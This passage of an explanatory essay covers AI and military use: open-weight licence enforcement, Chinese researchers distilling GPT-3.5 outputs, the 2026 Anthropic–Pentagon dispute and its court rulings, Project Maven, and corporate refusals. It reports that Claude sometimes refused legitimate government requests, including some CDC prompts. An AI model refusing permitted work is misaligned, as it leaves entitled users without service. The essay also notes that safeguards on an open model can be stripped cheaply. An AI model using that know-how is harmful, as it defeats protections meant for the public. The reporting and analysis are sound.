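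Courts do enforce public licences in general. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US appeals court ruled in 2008 that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence may infringe copyright. It is less certain that copyright protects a model's weights, because a training process sets them rather than a human author. The developer could also sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show that the user had accepted the terms, which someone who got the file from a friend might never have seen.

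The largest obstacle to enforcement is usually that the violator is in another country. Meta could have sued in California, but a judgment there would have had little effect on a Chinese military institute with no property in the United States. Meta would have needed a Chinese court to enforce it against China's own army, and governments can often claim immunity from foreign lawsuits over military activities. Meta would also have struggled to prove damages, because it gives the model away.

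It is unclear whether anyone has enforced a weapons clause in court. Reuters reported Meta's objection to ChatBIT but no lawsuit. A clause is more useful against a company that sells in several countries and has assets a court can seize. Such a company might remove the model after a lawyer's letter, without the dispute becoming public. Developers can also report a user to their government, which can impose sanctions without proving that the user breached the licence.

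### Options before release

Since the developer can do little after release, most of its control lies in what it publishes. It can release a model in stages, starting with a small version and watching how people use it. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the full one in November. An army could wait for the full version, however. Nine months may be long enough to notice spam, but military projects take longer to discover. The ChatBIT paper appeared 16 months after the first Llama model was released, and Reuters reported on it almost five months later.

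A developer can give the weights only to people it has vetted. Meta tried this with the first Llama, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Keeping the strongest model on the developer's own servers is safer, and it does withhold some capability, since the open Kimi K3 did much worse than the hosted Opus 5 in Anthropic's drone tests. But keeping models on servers would not have affected the V2U, whose software has to be small enough to run on its onboard computer.

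Outsiders can also copy part of a hosted model's ability by training another model on its answers, as Khlaaf and colleagues pointed out. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on this. One Chinese army unit could not send secret work to a foreign company, so its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries that they could use inside military networks. Withholding weights still helps because such copies are imperfect, but it helps less than it seems to.

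One developer's restraint also does little if others publish similar models. China's government could restrict several of the main publishers at once. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that some analysts expected tighter rules, while *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. A restriction might keep future Kimi models from a missile cell in Yemen, but China's own army would presumably still have access to them.

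Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising for biological weapons than for drones. If a model never learns the rare details of how to make a virus more dangerous, a user has to find those details before they can train the model on them. Drone software relies mostly on ordinary control theory and image recognition, which a developer could not remove without making the model far less useful to farmers and film crews. Armies also have their own data. In 2025, Russia's army began to collect drone footage in a database for training AI, so leaving tanks out of a public vision model would barely delay it.

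Governments can try to control chips instead, but drones need only small, cheap ones. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia told Kramer that it sells the product to students and start-ups in many countries. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers trade it widely. Export controls can raise the price and delay delivery, which may matter to an army that wants tens of thousands but will seldom stop a workshop that needs ten.

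### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of open release argue that defenders use the same models. The House committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source tool from China with a DeepSeek model. The tool was made for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to find weaknesses in its network by attacking it, so the banks could have run it on their own systems first. If Russian drones use YOLOv5, Ukrainian engineers can download it and look for camouflage that confuses it, although they would get better results with the retrained version from a captured drone. Defence may still lag, because a bank that leaves even one weakness unfixed can be breached.

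Open release also helps smaller states that can't afford to train their own models, because they don't have to depend on a foreign company. In 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and Russia, endorsed open-source development as a way for members to build their own AI research. Their statement covers only civilian uses, but Bondar warns that the same tools can help Russia's defence industry.

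Safety researchers also benefit, because they can study a published model without its developer's consent. The US standards agency NIST examined a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under American trade restrictions, and found it the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking. The House committee says someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Access to the weights allows researchers to measure this weakness and attackers to exploit it.

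Even so, the committee recommends building an open American alternative to the Chinese models, so that companies have a cheap model they can trust. Because the model would be open, a Russian drone team could also download it.

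## Who sets the limits when the customer is a government?

A company that sells access to its model can write limits into the contract, unlike one that publishes the model's weights, but a government customer can refuse to sign. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two such limits in early 2026, and the two federal courts that heard the dispute came to different conclusions.

### The contract and its two limits

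American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon also used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a good relationship in those years. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and government customers praised the model.

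The Pentagon's terms for using Claude were already looser than the public ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic had almost no way to enforce these limits. It couldn't see what the Pentagon typed. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the scoring software couldn't block a request. Training was the only technical limit, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests may refuse them wherever it runs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude had more than once failed to do what government users asked because of restrictions Anthropic had built in.

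### The February ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, which extended the dispute to all of Anthropic's work for the Pentagon.

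Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, traded emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Michael had two complaints about Anthropic as a supplier. He said that at a December meeting, its leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding,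 and Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needs it.

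Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even in its civilian business.

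Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No company had previously been publicly designated under the older law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to file in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, sole authority over challenges under the newer law.

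### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

In March, Lin suspended Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim challenging them.

Congress passed § 3252 in 2010 to protect military computer systems from attacks through their suppliers. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition.

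The government had little evidence. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The installed model doesn't change, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before it replaces the old one. The government stopped relying on the claim about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, which might hide faults in a future version.

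Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. To prove this, a company must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway, but Lin did not think it had proved this. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth complained in his post of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

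She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. That might have made a practical difference, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no remote access to Claude.

Lin wrote in her March ruling, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that who should set the limits on military AI is a public policy question that was "not for this Court to answer". In August, she wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI supplier. The Pentagon could therefore have let the contract lapse over the two limits without breaking the law.

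### The appeals court's ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit reviewed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). It also reviewed the Pentagon's 3 June refusal to reconsider, which Anthropic had challenged in a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The judges had already declined in April to suspend the designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

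Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. The judges did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but they thought the law concerned a supplier's actions rather than its reasons for them.

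They also took a different view of Anthropic's control over Claude. In April, they had asked whether the company could affect its models before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Lin had treated this factual question as decisive. The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes each version through training and held that this was enough, because the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the May hearing, saying that AI would be "totally different" three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

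The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation, and that Hegseth could exclude it entirely without examining every contractor's use of Claude. The majority accepted that he had needed to act quickly, and pointed out that Anthropic had since seen the evidence and replied to it without changing his mind.

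Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" show that Congress meant deceptive acts, and that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being called a national security threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, shares this concern.

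Henderson's reading of the statute is better than the majority's, though the text gives both some support. Congress put "maliciously" before one act on its list and left it out before "manipulate", which supports the majority. But "otherwise" suggests that the manipulation should resemble the other acts listed, and stating limits in a contract is not much like sabotage.

### How the two rulings fit together

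| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation | The FASCSA designation and the refusal to reconsider it |
| Whose acts create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
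| Result | All three measures unlawful | The designation stands |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, even when a contractor would be the one using it. But they don't let the government ban Claude from every federal agency or stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

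It is less clear whether a contractor may use Claude to write software that it then sells to the Pentagon. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told Lin the § 3252 designation would not prevent this. But that designation is the one she struck down, and the FASCSA designation may be broader.

The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's sweeping orders, which came with insults, while the D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower exclusion. A government can have a good reason for a narrow measure even if its reason for a broad one is bad. But both designations relied on Michael's memo, in which he complained about Anthropic's contract terms and its statements to the press. Lin gave more weight to the complaint about the press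 statements, while the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the one about the contract terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In the meantime, the FASCSA designation remains in force.

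### The government's argument

The case for lawful-use terms goes roughly as follows:

- Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces and appoints the defence secretary, so these officials answer for how the country fights.
- A supplier that forbids a lawful use of its product takes part of that decision away from them.
- A commander who relies on such a supplier may lose a vital tool during an operation.
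- The Pentagon should therefore buy AI only from companies that accept every lawful use.

Hardly anyone disputes that elected officials should direct a war. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks, and Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But that authority does not entitle them to any particular company's help, and Hegseth could still have built autonomous weapons with another supplier's model.

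Hegseth's word "veto" overstates Anthropic's control. A veto normally blocks a particular decision, but Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon was doing with Claude. It had set two general limits in advance, much as a manufacturer might tell the army that the truck it is selling is not built to carry explosives.

Michael's account of the December meeting is more troubling. If a ship's crew had seconds to respond to a swarm of incoming drones, an officer should not have to phone a company in San Francisco for permission. But the two sides could have solved that problem by agreeing beforehand on exceptions for missile and drone defence.

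The operational risk is real, though the Pentagon described it badly. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic can't switch off an installed model, but a model can refuse a request because of its training. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Nobody suspected malice, and Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, but an army might not have time to wait for a fix.

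Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Signing lawful-use terms would not remove that uncertainty, because any company's model may refuse an unusual request or get it wrong even when the contract permits the use. The Pentagon would reduce this risk more by testing each version thoroughly and keeping a second supplier ready.

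Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that the Pentagon should stop buying from Anthropic and does not justify forbidding a boot maker to use Claude. A Lawfare article published soon after the announcements took a similar view. It accepted that there were concerns about Anthropic's reliability as Claude's vendor, but found serious legal problems with what Trump and Hegseth had done.

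### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case starts from a seller's freedom to choose its terms, which even people who dislike the company's stance often accept. The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* accuses Anthropic of campaigning against policies that didn't exist, yet argues that the company may sell to whomever it likes and that the Pentagon should have quietly found another vendor. As with usage policies, the argument is weaker if the customer has no other supplier, but Hegseth told Amodei that he had many.

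The next step in the argument is that Claude is not reliable enough for the two forbidden uses. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic is well placed to judge this because it trains the model and studies its failures. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) supports this view, describing the most advanced models as "brittle, particularly in adversarial settings" and saying that AI companies lack mature ways to test them for high-stakes security work.

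Anthropic has not presented its limits as resting only on reliability, which would mean they ended once a model passed suitable tests. It said that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values". Concerns about reliability also don't explain the surveillance limit well. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but a model that followed a mass surveillance order perfectly would be more worrying than one that kept making mistakes.

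Anthropic has a stronger case for the surveillance limit because the law has fallen behind the technology. An agency can lawfully buy location records from a broker. An analyst could use them to follow a few people, but a model could work out where millions of people live, worship and see a doctor, and whom they meet. A contributor to Lawfare argued that "lawful" now covers much more than it used to, because Congress wrote the surveillance laws long before AI could monitor millions of people at once.

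This is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but not for Anthropic to decide the new rules. Still, until Congress acts, lawful-use terms let executive branch officials decide how far surveillance may go, often without voters' knowledge and with their own lawyers interpreting the law. An openly stated limit in a contract seems a reasonable stopgap, since the government can reject it and buy elsewhere.

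### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI now all supply the Pentagon on broader terms than Anthropic would accept. OpenAI's written limits cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's. Google reportedly has no veto over operations, and outsiders know least about xAI's terms.

A written limit adds little if it only forbids what is already illegal. OpenAI's later clause against tracking Americans with purchased data adds more, because buying such data is otherwise lawful. A clause like this gives a cautious official a reason to refuse and a whistleblower a rule to cite. But OpenAI may never learn that the clause was broken if it happens on a classified network.

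Technical limits depend less on the customer's honesty. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in the cloud, so OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement probably prevents some autonomous weapons. It would not prevent a cloud model from choosing targets for weapons that stay connected. OpenAI's safety filters have a similar weakness with surveillance, because a request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether the lists contain suspects or protesters.

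In an internal memo on 27 February, Amodei called OpenAI's agreed safety layer "safety theater", according to a news report that the government cited in court. He was hardly neutral, since OpenAI was a rival that had just announced a deal with the customer he had lost. If the filters do work, they could still cause trouble for OpenAI, because they give it control over what its model will refuse to do, and the D.C. Circuit's majority held that such control can make a supplier a risk. The Pentagon has accepted the filters, but it could change its mind after an inconvenient refusal.

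The OpenAI engineers who work alongside officials may notice a misuse that no filter would catch, such as a harmless-looking database that officials are using to track journalists. But secrecy rules may prevent them from telling the public, and perhaps most of their own managers. They could help more if the contract let them suspend a use or report it to an independent inspector. The known terms don't show whether they can do either.

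### Rules for every supplier

Several commentators on the dispute and the lawsuits want Congress to settle the questions the two sides could not. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should decide on surveillance, autonomous weapons and the meaning of "all lawful uses". Raul (2026), who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, also calls for legislation in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*.

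A surveillance law could require agencies to get a warrant before using AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, including data they had bought. A weapons law could specify which decisions a person must make and which tests a system must pass before an army uses it. Either law would bind xAI as much as Anthropic. Supporters of lawful-use terms should have no objection in principle, since these terms already require the Pentagon to obey whatever laws Congress passes.

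Congress might set looser limits than Anthropic's, or none. The company would then have to decide whether its own limits were only meant to last until the law caught up, or whether it would still refuse. Its references to its values suggest that it might refuse, and under Lin's reasoning the government could not punish it for explaining why.

Better purchasing rules could address some of the Pentagon's worries. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a company's red lines matter only if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them up. A purchasing rule could require each supplier to disclose, before signing, what it has trained its model to refuse, and to report any changes in later versions. The supplier would also have to let the Pentagon keep the old version while it tested the new one or looked for a replacement. Commanders would then know in advance what the model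 won't do, which is most of what the Pentagon needs to prevent a sudden failure.

Congress could also rewrite FASCSA so that "manipulate" covers only deceptive acts, as Henderson thinks it already does. The Pentagon could still turn down a supplier whose terms it disliked, but it could not call that supplier a security risk just for stating them. It would then be safer for contractors to admit a model's limits during negotiations, when the Pentagon can still choose another model.

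## Does a company's refusal change what gets built?

Hours after the Pentagon punished Anthropic on 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude with ChatGPT on classified military systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Many people conclude from cases like this that refusing is pointless, because if the buyer can get much the same thing elsewhere, a refusal changes little except who gets paid. This substitution argument leads people to opposite conclusions. Those who want companies to supply the armed forces can say that a careful company might as well take the contract, since a careless one will otherwise get it, while those who favour public law can say that only a rule for every supplier would make a difference.

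The argument that a refusal changes little assumes that the substitute is about as good, costs about the same and arrives soon. But a replacement may take months to install, and the war may be over by then. The replacement may also cost more or work less well. A worse replacement isn't always what the refusing company would want, because an army may use a less accurate targeting model anyway and hit more people by mistake.

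A refusal can also lead rival companies to turn down such work, until doing so becomes normal in the industry. The public dispute may also push lawmakers or the buyer to change the rules. These effects are hard to measure because nobody knows what would have happened without the refusal.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. In one case, five people watched a single screen all day and still missed a lot, says Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of the project, in a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). She told Hendrix (2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, wanted Google's research lab DeepMind but could not get a reply. He ended up with Google Cloud,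 which was looking for customers.

Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 to supply computer vision software that identified objects in drone footage. Cukor also hoped for something more ambitious, which Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war". It would be a digital map on which officers could find coordinates and look up intelligence about them.

The press revealed Google's Maven contract with the Pentagon in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*. Fortune (2018) reported that the employees also wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that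 the company would let the contract expire in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven".

The protesters had ended Google's Maven contract, but they did not get the commitment they wanted from Google to turn down other military AI contracts. Google also kept some ties to Maven. Shortly before the contract expired, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and use Google's ordinary cloud computing service for part of it.

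Cukor, meanwhile, had gone to Palantir. The company was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data, not just build a screen to display it. It then spent six months developing a pilot in competition with other firms, and the pilot became the Maven Smart System. Other companies supplied algorithms. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American officers asked companies including Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and the military trained its software on the column of tanks heading for Kyiv.

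Maven is now far larger than the project Google left. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir in 2024 for up to $480 million and raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. For fiscal 2027 alone, the Pentagon has asked for more than $1.5 billion to give more people access. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon official speaking at a conference, the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Not all of them choose targets, since the system now also handles logistics and budgeting data. NATO has its own version, which became fully operational in June.

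The Google employees' protest against Project Maven did not prevent the Pentagon from getting the targeting system it wanted. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting team of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

Google's refusal may have delayed Maven. Cukor considered Google the best team in the world, and Manson says Maven's software was "extremely shonky" for years. In early trials in Somalia, the labels on the drone video flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using them. But the problems she describes came from outdated military computers and algorithms that labelled everything in sight, and Google might not have solved them any sooner.

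The protest had a clearer effect on Google's own rules. Within days of Greene's announcement, Google made a pledge not to build weapons that lasted until 2025. In October 2018, it also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. But the norm didn't spread far. Microsoft and Amazon stayed in the competition, and Google later shared in the contract that replaced JEDI.

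### Replacing Claude in the middle of a war

Claude was harder to replace than Google's software, at least at first. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Claude was the language model inside Maven when the United States went to war with Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that connecting models to these networks takes a lot of work, so he could not simply "turn on a few other models".

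The military therefore kept using Claude after the ban. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) described reports of Claude's use in the first days of March. On 17 March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had allowed six months for the handover, until late August. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago".

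The whole change was therefore due to take about seven months, and the Pentagon was never without a language model. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had reason to praise the replacements, and he may have been comparing new models with an old version of Claude. Still, nobody has published evidence that the replacements made the military noticeably worse at its work.

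None of this shows whether Anthropic's refusal prevented the uses it objected to. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used ChatGPT or Grok for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, though such work would probably be secret. OpenAI tightened the surveillance limits in its contract after a backlash from its staff and the public. It would probably have faced much less pressure to do so if Anthropic had quietly signed, so the tighter limits may be the refusal's most useful result.

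The dispute will probably make the next refusal less effective. Michael has promised "never again" to rely on a single model. If a supplier refused a use in 2027, several competitors would already be connected to the classified networks, and the Pentagon could switch to one of them much faster. Smaller companies have benefited too. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) found that little-known defence start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors.

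### Three suppliers and a coin toss

Suppose three companies could each write the software for a new weapon equally well, and each has a one-half chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, so the buyer has a seven-in-eight chance of getting its software.

One company's refusal stops the weapon only if both of the others refuse as well, which happens one time in four. Otherwise, the company just loses the order. With eight equal suppliers, the number that the Pentagon approved for classified networks in May, the chance of stopping the weapon would fall to one in 128.

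A shared pledge can change these figures by making each company more likely to refuse or by making the companies decide together. If the three agreed to decide by a single coin toss, all three would refuse together half the time, although no company would be more likely to refuse than before.

| Arrangement | Chance that all three refuse |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, with a 50% chance of refusing | 12.5% |
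| All three follow one shared coin toss | 50% |
| All three sign a pledge, and each then refuses 80% of the time | 51% |
| Two sign, and the third still refuses 50% of the time | 32% |
| Two sign, and the third always sells | 0% |
| The government punishes refusal, and each refuses only 20% of the time | 0.8% |
| The law punishes selling, and each refuses 95% of the time | 86% |

The percentages after a pledge or penalty are invented, but a single company that always sells would defeat any pledge. A penalty for refusing also has a strong effect, because it reaches every company that might have joined the refusal. Google had seen what happened to Anthropic by the time it agreed terms for classified networks in April, though it may have signed for other reasons.

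The AI companies had a chance to refuse together. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that in February the Pentagon was pressing four of them to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". If all four had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use weaker models. But each of the others stood to gain if Anthropic alone held out. Competitors who agree not to supply a customer may also break competition law, so the companies' lawyers might have advised against even discussing a joint refusal.

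### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, six robotics companies signed an open letter pledging not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help anyone else do so. The signatories were Boston Dynamics (known for its four-legged robot Spot), Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. They also promised to check what customers planned to do with the robots "when possible", and to look for technical features that might reduce the risk. They did not object to the weapons that governments already used.

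Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company that sells robot dogs to the US military, did not sign the pledge. A year earlier, one of its robots had appeared at an army trade show in Washington with a rifle on its back. The companies that signed sold mainly to factories, warehouses and laboratories, so they had little to lose. The pledge did not cover the American supplier most likely to get an order for an armed robot.

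Several armed robot dogs have appeared since. In 2024, US Marine special operations forces tested Ghost Robotics robot dogs fitted with remotely operated guns, and the US Army took one with a rifle to Saudi Arabia for trials. That May, China's army fired a rifle from a robot dog during an exercise with Cambodia. The robot closely resembled a Unitree model, although Unitree said it did not sell to the army. Chinese state arms makers have also built their own, and their "robot wolves" appeared in a military parade in Beijing in September 2025.

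None of the six signatories is publicly known to have sold an armed robot since the pledge, so they may well have kept their word. But Unitree sells robot dogs to the public for a few thousand dollars, and a buyer can mount a gun on one without asking the company. Open Robotics had even less control over the use of ROS, a free set of software tools that it maintained and that many robots run on. ROS's licences allow military use, and the US Army already had a programme for a military version.

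There is no sign that the pledge kept armed robots from any army that wanted them, though it probably made them slightly harder to get, because a buyer who wanted the maker's help had fewer companies to ask. It could also help a Boston Dynamics salesperson turn down a customer who wanted to arm the company's robots.

### Contracts, staff and customers

Google gave up a contract that it had described to staff as worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept reported, however, that its executives had hoped the work would be worth $250 million a year and that Maven would lead to other defence contracts. By withdrawing, Google avoided a longer fight with employees it could not easily replace. The 4,000 who signed the protest letter were only about 5 per cent of its parent company's workforce, but AI researchers were scarce and could quickly find other jobs.

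Employees have had less influence since then. Manson told Hendrix that many companies now let people who object to government work move to another part of the business, which satisfies some of them and makes a mass protest less likely. Employers have also become tougher. In April 2024, Google fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel.

Anthropic lost more than Google did, because the government ended its work and also punished it. It lost a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and business from firms that sell to the military. One investor said that ten of his start-ups had stopped using Claude for defence work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They may still have used it for other work. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon also provoked a reaction against the company, so a company can't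 assume that agreeing to supply the military will help it keep its staff and customers.

### Refusing whatever the result

Google's employees wrote in their letter that the company "should not be in the business of war". Palantir's later success with Maven does not refute this claim about what Google should do, because someone may think it wrong to help build a weapon even if it will get built anyway.

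In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of a refusal that would not stop the work. George, a chemist who badly needs a job, is offered one in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such research, but if he declines, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought it also matters that George would be spending his days on work he believes is wrong.

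A company that refuses on such grounds doesn't have to show that its refusal stopped anything, but it shouldn't claim that it did. It may have to accept a worse result if the company that replaces it is less careful. Anthropic gives two kinds of reason. Its appeal to its values is like George's reason. Its warning about Claude's reliability is about results, and it carries less weight if the Pentagon can use another model that is just as unreliable.

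The availability of other suppliers is also a poor excuse for taking the contract. In the example of the three suppliers, each could say that the other two would have sold the software anyway. If that excused one of them, it would excuse all three, and none of them would be responsible for a weapon they could have prevented by refusing together.
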